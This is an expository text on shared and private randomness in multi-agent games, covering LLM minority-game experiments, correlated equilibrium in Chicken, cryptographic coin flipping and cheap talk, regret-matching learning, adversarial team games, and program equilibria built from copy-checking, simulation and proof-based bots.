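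Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, measured this in the *minority game*, where an odd number of players repeatedly choose between two sides and those on the less crowded side win. Winners get 1 and losers get −1. With 11 players, at most five can win, so the best possible average is −0.09 per round. If all of them toss fair coins, the average is −0.25. Eleven instances of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged −0.26, close to the coin-toss result, while 11 instances of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged −0.40. The experiment was small. The all-Pro group played only two runs of 100 rounds, and the analysis used the last 50 rounds of each.

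The correlation between any two Pro instances' choices was only 0.16, but a weak correlation matters more as the group grows. With N players who favour neither side overall, the variance of the gap between the two sides is

1 + (N − 1)ρ

times what fair coins would produce, where ρ is the correlation between two players. For 11 players and ρ = 0.16, this is 2.6, close to the 2.59 that Chong and colleagues measured. For 1,000 players it would be about 161. Fair coins would typically divide 1,000 players about 516 to 484, but players with this correlation would typically divide about 700 to 300.

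Giving each instance a private random number did not solve the problem. Correlation between the Pro instances fell in two of the three mixed groups where Chong and colleagues could compare it, but few choices followed the number. The Pro instances did not regain an advantage over the weaker model.

Similar reasoning can cause trouble even among agents that aren't exact copies. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents with different personalities repeatedly decide whether to request a resource that could serve only one or two of them. If each agent had requested it at random, with probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, the system would have overloaded 26% to 31% of the time. It overloaded 54% of the time with smaller models and 72.5% with larger ones, though the two sets of runs also differed in other ways. Mori and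 Johnson point out that the agents could safely have used the same random policy if their random draws were independent; the danger comes from applying similar fixed reasoning to the same history.

A developer can check for this by running many instances together and comparing how many choose each option with what independent draws would produce. Testing one instance at a time will miss the problem. A test that gives instances different seeds can also miss it if the deployed instances share one. Giving every test instance the same seed can make too many of them choose the same option, even if that wouldn't happen in deployment.

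## Shared random signals, correlated equilibrium and teams

A shared seed does not help identical copies that have no labels. Agents that know which role they have can use shared randomness to coordinate, even if they want different things. How much they gain depends on how much of the random draw each agent sees.

### A game of Chicken

Suppose two delivery robots from rival companies meet at a doorway that only one can pass through at a time. Each can yield or go. Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

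| | Column yields | Column goes |
|---|---|---|
| Row yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Row goes | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each robot's best choice is the opposite of the other's. Game theorists call this game Chicken, and Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gives it these payoffs. In its two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, one robot yields and the other goes. In a third equilibrium, both robots randomise. If the other robot yields with probability p, yielding earns 6p + 2(1 − p) on average and going earns 7p. These are equal when p is 2/3, so each robot yields two times in three and earns 4.67 on average, and the two collide one time in nine.

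Suppose both robots can see the same coin, and Row yields on heads and Column yields on tails. Neither can gain by ignoring the coin, because the other will follow it. They never collide, but they never both yield either, so each earns an average of 4.5.

A mediator can do better by giving each robot private advice. Suppose it draws "both yield" with probability 1/2, "only Row yields" with probability 1/4 and "only Column yields" with probability 1/4, then tells each robot only its own part. If both obey, each earns 0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 7 = 5.25 on average.

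Neither robot has a reason to disobey. A robot advised to go can infer that the other was advised to yield, so it gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by yielding. A robot advised to yield can't tell what the other will do. It gets this advice in three-quarters of all draws, and both robots get it in half, so the other robot will yield with probability 2/3. On average, obeying earns 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3, and going earns 7 × 2/3, both of which are about 4.67.

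Aumann introduced this idea in 1974 under the name *correlated equilibrium*. It is a joint distribution over recommended actions in which each player, seeing only their own recommendation, does best by following it.

| How the robots choose | Average payoff for each |
|---|---|
| A coin that both can see | 4.5 |
| Independent private coins | 4.67 |
| Private advice, with a 1/3 chance of each outcome except a collision | 5 |
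| The best private advice | 5.25 |

### Finding the best advice

A distribution P is a correlated equilibrium if it satisfies an inequality for every player, every action a that the player might be advised to take, and every alternative b:

sum_t P(a, t) [u(a, t) − u(b, t)] ≥ 0

Here t runs over the other players' possible actions, and u is the player's own payoff. The left side is the average gain from following the advice "a" instead of switching to b, multiplied by the probability of receiving that advice.

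In Chicken, let x be the probability that both robots yield, y the probability that only Row does (and the same for Column), and z the probability that neither does. The conditions are

Advice to yield: 6x + 2y ≥ 7x, so 2y ≥ x

Advice to go: 7y ≥ 6y + 2z, so y ≥ 2z

The probabilities must also satisfy x + 2y + z = 1, and each robot's average payoff is 6x + 9y. None of these expressions multiplies one unknown by another, so finding the highest payoff is a *linear programme*, which standard software solves efficiently. The payoff is highest when x = 1/2, y = 1/4 and z = 0.

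Shared signals can also do harm. The lowest payoff that satisfies the same conditions is 3.6, with x = 0, y = 2/5 and z = 1/5. The robots then collide one time in five. Both would do better with independent coins, but neither can gain by being the only one to ignore its advice. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen map the full range of payoffs for this game in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*. When both players earn the same, their payoffs range from 3.6 to 5.25.

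A Nash equilibrium must also satisfy these inequalities, but with the players choosing independently. The probability of each outcome is the product of the players' separate probabilities, so the problem is no longer linear. According to Hubáček and Yeo's *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, nobody knows an efficient way to find a Nash equilibrium in general. The linear programme can still be large, because it needs one unknown for every combination of actions. With ten players and two actions each, there are 20 inequalities but 1,024 unknowns.

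The best advice in Chicken leaves a robot indifferent between yielding and not yielding when it is advised to yield. A designer who doubts that an indifferent robot will obey can change the advice to make obeying slightly better. With x = 0.48 and y = 0.26, a robot gains about 0.05 by yielding when advised to, and each robot's average payoff falls only to 5.22.

### Advice that everyone can see

The mediator's scheme fails if both robots see the whole draw. When the draw is "both yield", each knows the other is about to yield, so each goes and they collide. If everybody sees a signal, the players must play a Nash equilibrium after every value of it, because otherwise one of them would gain by deviating. A public signal can therefore produce only mixtures of Nash equilibria. In Chicken, no such mixture gives the robots a combined payoff above 9.33, while the best private advice gives them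 10.5.

A developer can make advice public by accident. Suppose the mediator is a program that computes both recommendations from one seed, and both robots have the program and the seed. Each can then work out the other's advice. To keep the advice private, the developer has to keep the seed on a server that sends each robot only its own recommendation.

Public signals are still useful for choosing among equilibria. In one of Aumann's examples, two players want to make matching choices, but one match gives them 2 and 1 and the other gives them 1 and 2. If they fail to match, they get nothing. A coin that both can see gives each player 1.5 on average, while the equilibrium with independent coins gives each only 0.67. Even in Chicken, a public coin can beat private ones if the payoffs are different. *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, by Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, uses a version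 where each player gets 4 if both yield. If only one yields, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. A public coin then gives each player 3 on average, compared with 2.5 for private coins and 3.33 for private advice with three equally likely outcomes.

A shared signal can't help players if its advice is never worth following. Aumann describes a prisoner's dilemma in which two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets nothing. If a coin flip decided who defects, they would average 3 each, which is more than they get when both cooperate. But defecting gives a player more whatever the other does, so the player told to cooperate will refuse.

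Players can also gain from *not* seeing a signal. In another of Aumann's examples, the first player picks a row, the second a column and the third one of three tables. In the middle table, all three get 2 if the first two choose top and left, or bottom and right, and nothing otherwise. The first two can use a shared coin to pick between these combinations. If the third player can't see the coin, they expect 2 from the middle table and only 1.5 from either of the others. A third player who could see it would switch to whichever outer table gives them 3 for that combination. The first two would then get nothing and have a reason to change their choices. No Nash equilibrium gives any player more than 1, so even the third player gains from a coin that only the first two can see.

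### Flipping a coin over the telephone

Rival agents may not trust anybody to toss a coin for them. Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, imagines a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and must decide who gets the car. Neither will accept a coin toss that only the other can see.

In Blum's method, Alice commits to a secret number and Bob guesses which of two classes it belongs to. Bob first multiplies two large primes of a suitable kind and sends Alice the product n. Alice picks her number x, divides its square by n and sends Bob the remainder. If n is 21 and x is 2, she sends 4. The numbers below 21 whose squares leave this remainder are 2, 5, 16 and 19. The Jacobi symbol, which is quick to calculate, puts 2 and 19 in one class and 5 and 16 in the other. Bob has no way to tell which class Alice's number is in, so his guess is right half the time. After he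 guesses, Alice reveals her number.

If Bob guesses the class of 2 and 19, Alice might want to pretend that her number was 5, but she would have to find 5 from 2 and 21. Anyone who knows both 2 and 5 can find a factor of n, because their difference, 3, divides 21. Cheating is therefore as hard as factoring n. Blum proposed 80-digit primes, whose product no computer of the time could factor within years.

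Alice knows the result as soon as Bob guesses, but Bob doesn't know it until she reveals her number, so she can hang up if she has lost. Blum's remedy is for both parties to sign their messages so that a judge can make them finish. Without a judge, whether Alice gains by quitting depends on what happens next. If a quitter forfeits the car, she has no reason to quit. If Bob instead has to toss a coin of his own, Alice wins half the time on the first toss and half of the remaining cases on the second, so her chance of winning rises to 75%.

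Forfeiting works only if Bob knows which result Alice wanted. Cryptographers therefore also study a stricter version, in which the honest party must end up with a nearly fair bit even if the other party quits. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that the bit can't be perfectly fair. In any two-party protocol with r rounds, a cheater can shift the honest party's probability away from 1/2 by at least 1/(8r + 2), according to *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* by Moran, Naor and Segev. Their own protocol limits the shift to about 1/(4r), which is about a quarter of a percentage point with 100 rounds.

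Their protocol hides which round settles the coin flip. In the simpler version, a secure set-up phase picks a secret round. Before that round, both parties receive meaningless random bits, and from that round on, both receive the real bit. If one party quits, the other uses the last bit it received. A cheater who dislikes the current bit can't tell whether it is the real one, and quitting in any round except the secret one gains nothing on average.

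More than two parties can flip a completely fair coin if most of them are honest and can broadcast messages to everyone. This is harder if any number of them may cheat. Buchbinder, Haitner and colleagues (2021) report in *Fair Coin Flipping* that for more than two decades, the best protocol for this case had a bias that grew in proportion to the number of parties.

### Replacing the mediator

A coin flip gives both parties the same result, so it can't produce the private advice that earns 5.25 in Chicken. Dodis and colleagues showed that two players can produce this advice too, by exchanging encrypted messages before the game. For the best advice in Chicken, the robots start with a list of four pairs: "yield, yield" twice, "yield, go" once and "go, yield" once. They then take these steps:

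1. Row shuffles the list, encrypts the two halves of each pair separately and sends everything to Column.
2. Column picks a pair at random. It re-encrypts Row's half, so that Row can't recognise which pair it came from, and sends it back.
3. Row decrypts this half and reads its own advice.
4. Row reveals all of Column's halves in their shuffled order, and Column reads the one it picked.

Column never sees Row's halves unencrypted, and Row never learns which pair Column picked. Each robot also has to prove, without revealing its secrets, that it followed the steps.

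This replaces the mediator, but Row still needs private randomness to shuffle, and Column needs it to pick. If Column can predict the output of Row's random number generator, it can reverse the shuffle and learn the advice Row received.

The method also assumes that the players have limited computing power. Imre Bárány showed that two players with unlimited computing power can reach only mixtures of Nash equilibria by talking, but four or more can reach any correlated equilibrium. Hubáček and Yeo note that the general methods are still far from the plain conversation game theorists first had in mind.

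Row reads its advice before Column does, so it could quit at that point. Dodis and colleagues have Column respond to quitting with whatever action limits Row's payoff most. In Chicken that action is "go", which leaves Row with at most 2. If Row is advised to yield, it expects 4.67 from continuing, so it has no reason to quit.

The threat is believable in Chicken because going is also Column's best action if it expects Row to yield. In other games, the punishment may also hurt the punisher, so a rational player might not carry it out. Hubáček and colleagues prove that no such protocol can achieve some correlated equilibria without empty threats, even though both players prefer them to every Nash equilibrium. In their examples, a player sometimes receives advice worth less to them than the game's only Nash equilibrium. If that player quits, the other player's only credible response is to play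 that equilibrium, which the quitter prefers to following the advice.

With deposits, players can avoid the need for private advice. Hubáček and Yeo propose a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain whose code everyone can read. Each player pays in a deposit, the contract publicly draws an outcome, and the players then play the game. Afterwards, each player reports whether the other followed the advice, so the contract doesn't have to observe the game. A player reported for disobeying loses the deposit.

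In Chicken, the contract could advise both robots to yield every time. A robot that went anyway would gain 1 but lose a deposit of 2, so both yield and earn 6 each. This is more than any correlated equilibrium can give both of them. But each robot must be able to see what the other did, and a robot could threaten to make a false report unless the other pays. Hubáček and Yeo show that giving both players equal payoffs protects a one-off game against such threats, if the players' identities are known and a court can punish extortion.

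### Reaching correlated equilibrium by learning

Players who meet repeatedly can reach correlated equilibrium without a mediator or any deliberate signal. Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* describes a rule for doing this, called *regret matching*. After each round, a player reconsiders the action it just took. If it yielded, for example, it calculates how much more it would have earned per round, averaged over all rounds so far, if it had gone every time it yielded. If that amount is positive, it switches to going in the next round with a probability proportional to the amount, and otherwise it yields again.

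Suppose that in ten rounds of Chicken, both robots yielded in six rounds, only Row yielded in two and only Column yielded in two. Row earned 6 × 6 + 2 × 2, or 40, in the eight rounds where it yielded. If it had gone in those rounds, it would have earned 6 × 7, or 42. Its regret is the difference of 2 divided by the ten rounds, or 0.2. The rule divides this regret by a constant that the designer chooses. If the constant is 20 and Row yielded in the last round, it goes in the next round with probability 0.01.

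Hart and Mas-Colell prove that if every player follows this rule, the outcome frequencies approach the set of correlated equilibria with probability 1. A positive regret is the amount by which the frequencies violate an obedience condition. In the ten rounds, x = 0.6 and y = 0.2, so in the condition for yielding, going earns 7x = 4.2 and yielding earns 6x + 2y = 4.0. The difference of 0.2 is Row's regret. Once all such regrets have shrunk to zero, no player could have gained by replacing one action with another throughout, which is what the obedience conditions require.

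Each player makes its own random draws, but their choices become correlated because they all respond to the same history. A developer who gives several agents separate sources of randomness can't assume that their actions will stay independent once they start learning from a shared history.

The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players approach. They could end up near the bad one, where the payoff is 3.6, and the frequencies need not settle at a single point. In *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell give a modified rule for players who know only their own possible actions and past payoffs, and not how many others are playing.

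In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, Foster and Vohra (1997) reached a similar result through forecasting. Each player forecasts what the other will do and takes the best action given that forecast. Forecasts are *calibrated* if they match the observed frequencies. For example, when a player forecasts a 70% chance that the other will yield, the other yields in about 70% of those rounds. If both players' forecasts are calibrated, the frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria.

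As with expert advice, a deterministic forecaster can't guarantee calibration against every opponent. An opponent who can compute the forecast in advance could make the forecasts miscalibrated by yielding exactly when the forecast chance of yielding is below 50%. Foster and Vohra prove that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated whatever the opponent does.

How players break ties also matters. In matching pennies, two players could both forecast a 50% chance of heads in every round, which makes heads and tails equally good. If both break the tie by showing heads in even-numbered rounds and tails in odd-numbered ones, their forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but their coins always match and the same player wins every time. Foster and Vohra therefore require a tie-breaking rule that doesn't change from round to round. Two programs that break ties by reading the same clock would violate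 this condition.

The distinction between public and private signals also applies to learning. In Kakade and Foster's *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, all the players respond to a single public forecast, and the frequencies of play then approach mixtures of Nash equilibria.

### Teams with a hidden seed

Members of a team all want the same outcome, so they need to hide advice only from the adversary, not from one another. In the two-teammates game, sharing a random seed that the adversary couldn't see raised the team's chance of winning from 1/4 to 1/2.

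In 1997, Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller analysed teams without a shared seed. Such a team does best by playing the team-maxmin equilibrium, which *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) describes as the Nash equilibrium with the highest expected utility for the team. Finding this equilibrium can be difficult even in a small game.

Suppose two guards protect three gates, and an attacker who knows their plan chooses one gate. The guards win if at least one of them is at that gate. If they don't randomize, the attacker chooses a gate they leave open, and they lose. If each guard independently picks a gate uniformly at random, any given gate is guarded with probability 1 − (2/3)², or 55.6%. This is a Nash equilibrium if the attacker also picks a gate uniformly, since neither guard can then do better by changing strategy alone.

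The guards can do better by specialising. One stands at gate 1 with probability 0.618 and otherwise at gate 3, and the other stands at gate 2 with probability 0.618 and otherwise at gate 3. Gates 1 and 2 are then each guarded 61.8% of the time. Gate 3 is guarded unless both guards are elsewhere, so its probability of being guarded is 1 − 0.618², which is also 61.8%. No other pair of independent strategies guarantees more.

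With a hidden shared seed, the guards can pick one gate at random to leave open and each cover one of the other two, which wins 66.7% of the time. The seed also makes the game much easier to solve, because the guards in effect become one player with three plans, and the minimax theorem applies. A shared seed helps far less here than in the two-teammates game, so an analyst has to work out its benefit for each problem.

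In longer games, teammates may also learn different things as they play, as when two colluding poker players see different cards. *Computational Results* distinguishes a *correlation device*, which advises the team only before play starts, from a *communication device*, which also makes recommendations during the game. If teammates can't communicate during play, the team resembles a single player with imperfect recall, because one member has to act without knowing what the other has seen. Randomly choosing a joint plan in advance can then achieve outcomes that randomizing separately at each move cannot.

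*Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies* (Farina 2020) studies how to find the best distribution of joint plans for two such teammates. Its algorithm was about a thousand times faster than the previous best on games that both could solve. A handful of plans is often enough, even in games with a huge number of them. If eight equally likely plans are enough, the team needs only three new shared random bits per game.

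### Does rationality lead to correlated equilibrium?

In his 1987 paper, Aumann goes further and claims that rational players end up in a correlated equilibrium even if nobody sends them a signal. He treats everything a player might be uncertain about, including what the other players will do, as part of the "state of the world". Each player has some information about the state and takes the action with the highest expected payoff given that information. Aumann proves that if all players do this in every possible state and start from the same prior probabilities, the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium.

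To prove this, suppose Row yields whenever its information makes yielding the best choice. An outsider who told Row only "you are going to yield" would be giving it less information than it already had. Yielding was best in each case the message covers, so it is also best on average across them. The obedience condition for yielding therefore holds, and the same argument works for every other action and player. As in Aumann's reading of mixed strategies, no player has to randomize.

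Critics mostly object to the shared prior, which Hédoin calls controversial in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (2016). Aumann defends it by arguing that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann also shows how much depends on it, using a zero-sum game in which the only sensible outcome is that the row player wins 1 from the column player. If the players' priors differ, their beliefs can lead them to choose strategies under which one of them will win 9 from the other, with each believing they have a two-in-three chance of being the winner. Both then expect to gain 3 on average, although their gains must add up to zero.

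Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, support Aumann's conclusion that Bayesian rationality leads to correlated equilibrium, but with a weaker assumption about priors. They extend to games the principle that a rational person won't accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, argues that Bayesian rationality doesn't inevitably lead to correlated equilibrium.

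The assumption fits some AI agents better than others. Two instances of one model with the same prompt plausibly start from the same beliefs, while two models from different companies may not. The theorem may still not apply to copies, because it also assumes that each player compares actions while holding the other players' choices fixed. Hofstadter's superrational players don't compare actions this way, so they can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though no correlated equilibrium recommends cooperating there. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) lists several alternative theories in which a player's beliefs about the others can depend on the action the player is considering.

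The theorem also doesn't help an agent choose. It describes what an outside observer should expect from players who have already worked out their best actions, and a game can have infinitely many correlated equilibria.

### Language models with shared signals

Few experiments have tested whether language-model agents follow private random advice. Recent work has mostly given them other kinds of shared information. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* gives each agent a score for how similar the other player is to it and finds that this can lead agents to cooperate. The score describes the other player and isn't drawn at random, so two agents can't use it to decide which of them should yield.

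In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), agents play a coordination game and communicate only through a public transcript. They speak in a fixed order, and each states an intended action, a confidence level and a one-sentence reason. Some agents are corrupted, and the others don't know which or how many. The transcript is a public signal because everyone reads it, so selfish agents could use it only to choose among Nash equilibria unless they encrypted some of their messages.

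Language models may not be very selfish. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that in two games, agents tended to maximise their combined payoff instead of moving towards a Nash equilibrium when the prompt covered several rounds and made clear that the game wasn't zero-sum. Agents like these might both yield in Chicken without any advice. But the result depended on the prompt and the model, so a developer can't be sure that the agents will behave the same way with a different opponent.

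Agents may also make mistakes when following advice. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) proposes a solution concept for games between people and AI, and uses one-shot decisions by language models as data. In quantal response models, players choose better actions more often than worse ones, but they err more often when the difference in payoff is smaller. Such a player would obey the mediator's advice to yield only about half the time, because yielding and going are worth the same. The advice with a built-in margin would help only slightly, because it makes obeying better by just 0.05. A mediator for real agents would need a larger margin and a test of how often they comply.

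An unintended signal can matter as much as a deliberate one. Sinishaw and colleagues use Nash equilibrium as the benchmark for agents without a shared signal, and note that agents who beat it must be coordinating in some other way. Before crediting such agents with good reasoning, a tester should check whether they can all see something that works as a shared seed, such as a timestamp or a request number.

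## Programs that read or simulate one another

Agents that can read each other's code can coordinate without any shared signal. In a *program game*, each player writes a program that receives the other programs' source code as input and chooses an action for the player. In an interview on episode 49 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026), Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that uses an AI system to decide its donations and publishes the system's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses program games to test language models.

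The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, here with these payoffs:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so players who choose their actions directly both defect and get 1 each. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has both players submit the same program instead. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Both programs cooperate, so each player gets 3. A player who submits any other program faces one that defects, and gets at most 1. The two programs are therefore a Nash equilibrium of the program game, which Tennenholtz calls a *program equilibrium*.

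### The coin in Tennenholtz's theorem

Tennenholtz also proves that every combination of payoffs the players can reach with independent mixed strategies is the outcome of some program equilibrium, provided it gives each player at least their *threat point*. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to with independent mixed strategies, if the player responds as well as possible. Game theorists call results of this kind *folk theorems*. In the proof, every player submits the same copy-checking program, and if one player's program differs, the others hold that player to their threat point.

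In the game of Chicken between two delivery robots, each robot's threat point is 2. With copy-checking programs, both robots can therefore yield and earn 6 each, as they did under the smart contract, but without deposits.

Unlike these two examples, the theorem requires randomness. A program in Tennenholtz's language ends with an instruction such as DO(0.3, 0.7), which means "take the first action with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.7". Tennenholtz notes that a computer limited to k binary digits can set these probabilities only to within 2^−k, but takes for granted that the computer can draw at random.

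Punishment can require a private random draw. Suppose the only way to punish a player for breaking an agreement is to play matching pennies against them for a prize of 1. With a private coin, the punishing program holds that player to 0.5 on average, so it can enforce an agreement worth 0.6 to them. Without a coin, the program always shows the same face, which the other player can read in the code. That player can then break the agreement and win 1 every time, so the agreement fails.

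Players can also choose at random which program to submit. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines a mixed program equilibrium this way, since each of its programs outputs a definite action. But the submitted code reveals the result of the random choice. If a player tosses a coin to choose between "always heads" and "always tails", the opponent's program can read the chosen program and know which action the player will take.

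### Why simulation needs a coin

Copy-checking is fragile. In the interview with AXRP, Oesterheld points out that both programs defect if one has an extra space, or if one words the same rule as "if the programs differ, defect, and otherwise cooperate". A sturdier program would respond to what the other program does, and the obvious way to find that out is to run it.

If both programs are deterministic and each simulates the other, neither finishes. Row's program runs Column's, which runs Row's, and so on. A faster computer would reach deeper levels sooner, but the programs would still never finish.

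*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that uses randomness to end the loop of mutual simulation. It cooperates with a small probability e. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the resulting action.

Suppose two such programs meet and e is 0.05. Each level has a 5% chance of being the last, so each program starts a chain of (1 − e)/e = 19 simulations on average. The innermost program cooperates, and each program above it copies the move of the one it simulated. Both original programs therefore always cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player instead submits a program that always defects, its opponent cooperates only 5% of the time, so the defector earns 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average. Oesterheld compares the method to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies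 the opponent's previous move.

A larger e means shorter chains but weaker punishment. Always defecting earns 1 + 4e, which is less than 3 as long as e is below 1/2. However, a program that defects only now and then can do better. If it defects with probability q, its opponent defects with probability (1 − e)q, and its average payoff is

3 + (3e − 1)q − (1 − e)q²

Defecting occasionally can earn more than 3 if e is above 1/3. At e = 0.4, always defecting earns 2.6, but defecting one time in six earns 3.02. The threshold depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives it as 2/3 when a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5.

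Each simulation needs a new random number. If every run restarts from the same seed, every level of simulation gets the same number. If that number is below 0.05, the program cooperates with anyone, including a program that always defects. The other 95% of the time, two such programs simulate each other forever.

### Cooperating by proof

Programs can also predict each other without randomness or simulation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses programs that reason about each other in formal logic. The simplest, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that two FairBots seem to face an infinite regress, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

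A result in logic called Löb's theorem removes the regress. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The proof system can prove this from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, and both programs find it and cooperate. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the system proves only true statements about the programs.

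A real program can't search for proofs forever, but the argument still works if the program searches up to a long enough limit. Duclaux and colleagues have formalized this limited version in the proof checker Lean and settled an open question about how two of these programs play against each other.

Proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, but running one is easy.

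Oesterheld shows that the coin-tossing program and FairBot cooperate with each other, so two players don't have to agree on a method in advance. The coin can prevent cooperation with PrudentBot, a stricter program meant to exploit opponents that cooperate with everybody. One version of PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a constant defector with at least some set probability. With e = 0.05, the coin-tossing program defects against a constant defector 95% of the time, so a PrudentBot that requires 90% will cooperate with it, but one that requires 99% will defect.

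### Three players

With three players, each program has two others to run, and each of those may run two more. If e is 0.05, there are 1.9 simulations on average at the first level, 3.6 at the second and 6.9 at the third. Cooper and colleagues show that the process may never end. Let f be the probability that it does. A program finishes if it cooperates at once or if both of its simulations finish, so

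f = e + (1 − e)f²

The solutions are 1 and e/(1 − e). When e is below 1/2, the smaller solution is correct, so with e = 0.05 the programs finish about 5% of the time.

A program can avoid this by simulating only one of the others, chosen at random. That is enough in a three-player prisoner's dilemma, where a program that sees a defection can defect too, but not in games where it has to punish the right player. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everybody 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If player 1's one simulation shows player 2 defecting, player 1 can't tell whom to fine, because player 2 may be cheating or may have seen player 3 cheat.

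### A shared random sequence

Both problems disappear if all the programs can read the same random sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. In Cooper and colleagues' scheme, a program first counts how many numbers come before the first one below e. If e is 0.05 and the sequence starts 0.62, 0.31, 0.90, 0.02, the count is 3, so the program is on step 3. It then runs all the programs, including itself, on steps 0, 1 and 2, by giving them the sequence with the first three, two or one numbers removed. A program on step 0 acts without simulating anyone. Every simulation is on an earlier step than the program that started it, so the process ends.

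The average number of steps is 19. Many of the simulations are identical, so programs that store their results need only one simulation per player on each step, or an average of 57 for three players. If they don't store results, their average running time is infinite when e is below 1/2, even though they are certain to finish.

The program now has a full history to react to, as if the players had met many times, so it can check who defected first. A simulated program can't determine how many steps follow its own, so it can't behave well in simulations and badly in the real game. Players in a repeated game that may stop after any round likewise can't tell how many rounds remain.

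Cooper and colleagues use this scheme to prove a folk theorem for programs that simulate each other. If players can reach some payoffs with a joint distribution over their actions, and each gets strictly more than their threat point, some program equilibrium produces those payoffs. This covers payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't. In the game where two players want to match but prefer different matches, programs with a shared random sequence can average 1.5 each, as players could by acting on the same coin flip. With independent draws, if both players get the same average payoff, it can't exceed 0.75.

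The programs also have private coins, but a simulation shows when a program has read its private coin, and the others can punish it for doing so. Without this rule, a program could base its defections on draws that the other programs don't share.

The players may be able to create the shared sequence themselves. Each player puts a random string of bits in their program, and the programs combine the strings so that each bit of the result is 1 if an odd number of the players' bits in that position are 1. If at least one player picks their string uniformly at random and the others choose theirs without seeing it, the result is also uniformly random. A pseudorandom generator can then stretch the result into a long sequence.

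However, because the number of seeds is finite, there is a highest possible step. A program that finds it is on that step can't be in a simulation, so it can safely defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that long strings would make this step too hard to find. Replacing the coin with a fixed limit on the number of levels would also create a last step, which would be much easier to find.

### Private coins only

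Each program can instead count steps in its own random sequence. The programs still finish, but they can no longer enforce every agreement. Cooper and colleagues show this with three numbered pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If one runs off with the gold, that pirate gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two or three run off, the two with the lowest numbers get 14 each. Any two pirates can stop this by each hiring a lawyer, and then everybody gets 9. If only one pirate hires a lawyer and anyone runs off, the lawyer is useless because that pirate has no money to pay.

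Copy-checking programs can enforce the equal split without any coin, and simulating programs can do it with a shared random sequence. Suppose, though, that the simulating programs have only private coins, and pirate 1's program runs off with probability 3/4. It decides using a number far enough along its sequence that all the simulations started by any one program use the same number. Then, with probability 3/4, pirate 1 runs off in all of pirate 2's simulations, and otherwise in none. The same holds independently for pirate 3's simulations. Pirates 2 and 3 therefore both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, and are no more likely to do so when the real pirate 1 runs off. Pirate 1 earns 10.75 on average, which is more than 10. If the others respond by running off instead, pirate 1 still earns 10.66.

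No cleverer simulation can solve this. To prove it, Cooper and colleagues define a program's step as the greatest depth that its simulations reach, which depends on its private draws. A program can notice a deviation only if the deviation starts on an earlier step than its own. Suppose that some set of programs did enforce the equal split:

1. Take the latest step that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4, and let pirate 1 run off on that step and all later ones.
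2. Running off in response can't deter this, since pirate 1 would still earn at least 3/4 × 14 = 10.5. The others must use lawyers.
3. Even if pirate 3 always hires a lawyer, pirate 1 profits unless pirate 2 hires one with probability at least 3/4. Pirate 2 must therefore get at least one step further than pirate 1's chosen step, with probability at least 3/4.
4. Now let pirate 2 run off from that further step onwards. By the same reasoning, pirate 1 must get beyond it with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice made in step 1.

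The proof doesn't apply to programs that compare each other's text, or to programs that punish by never halting. Nobody has yet worked out exactly which agreements programs can enforce using private coins.

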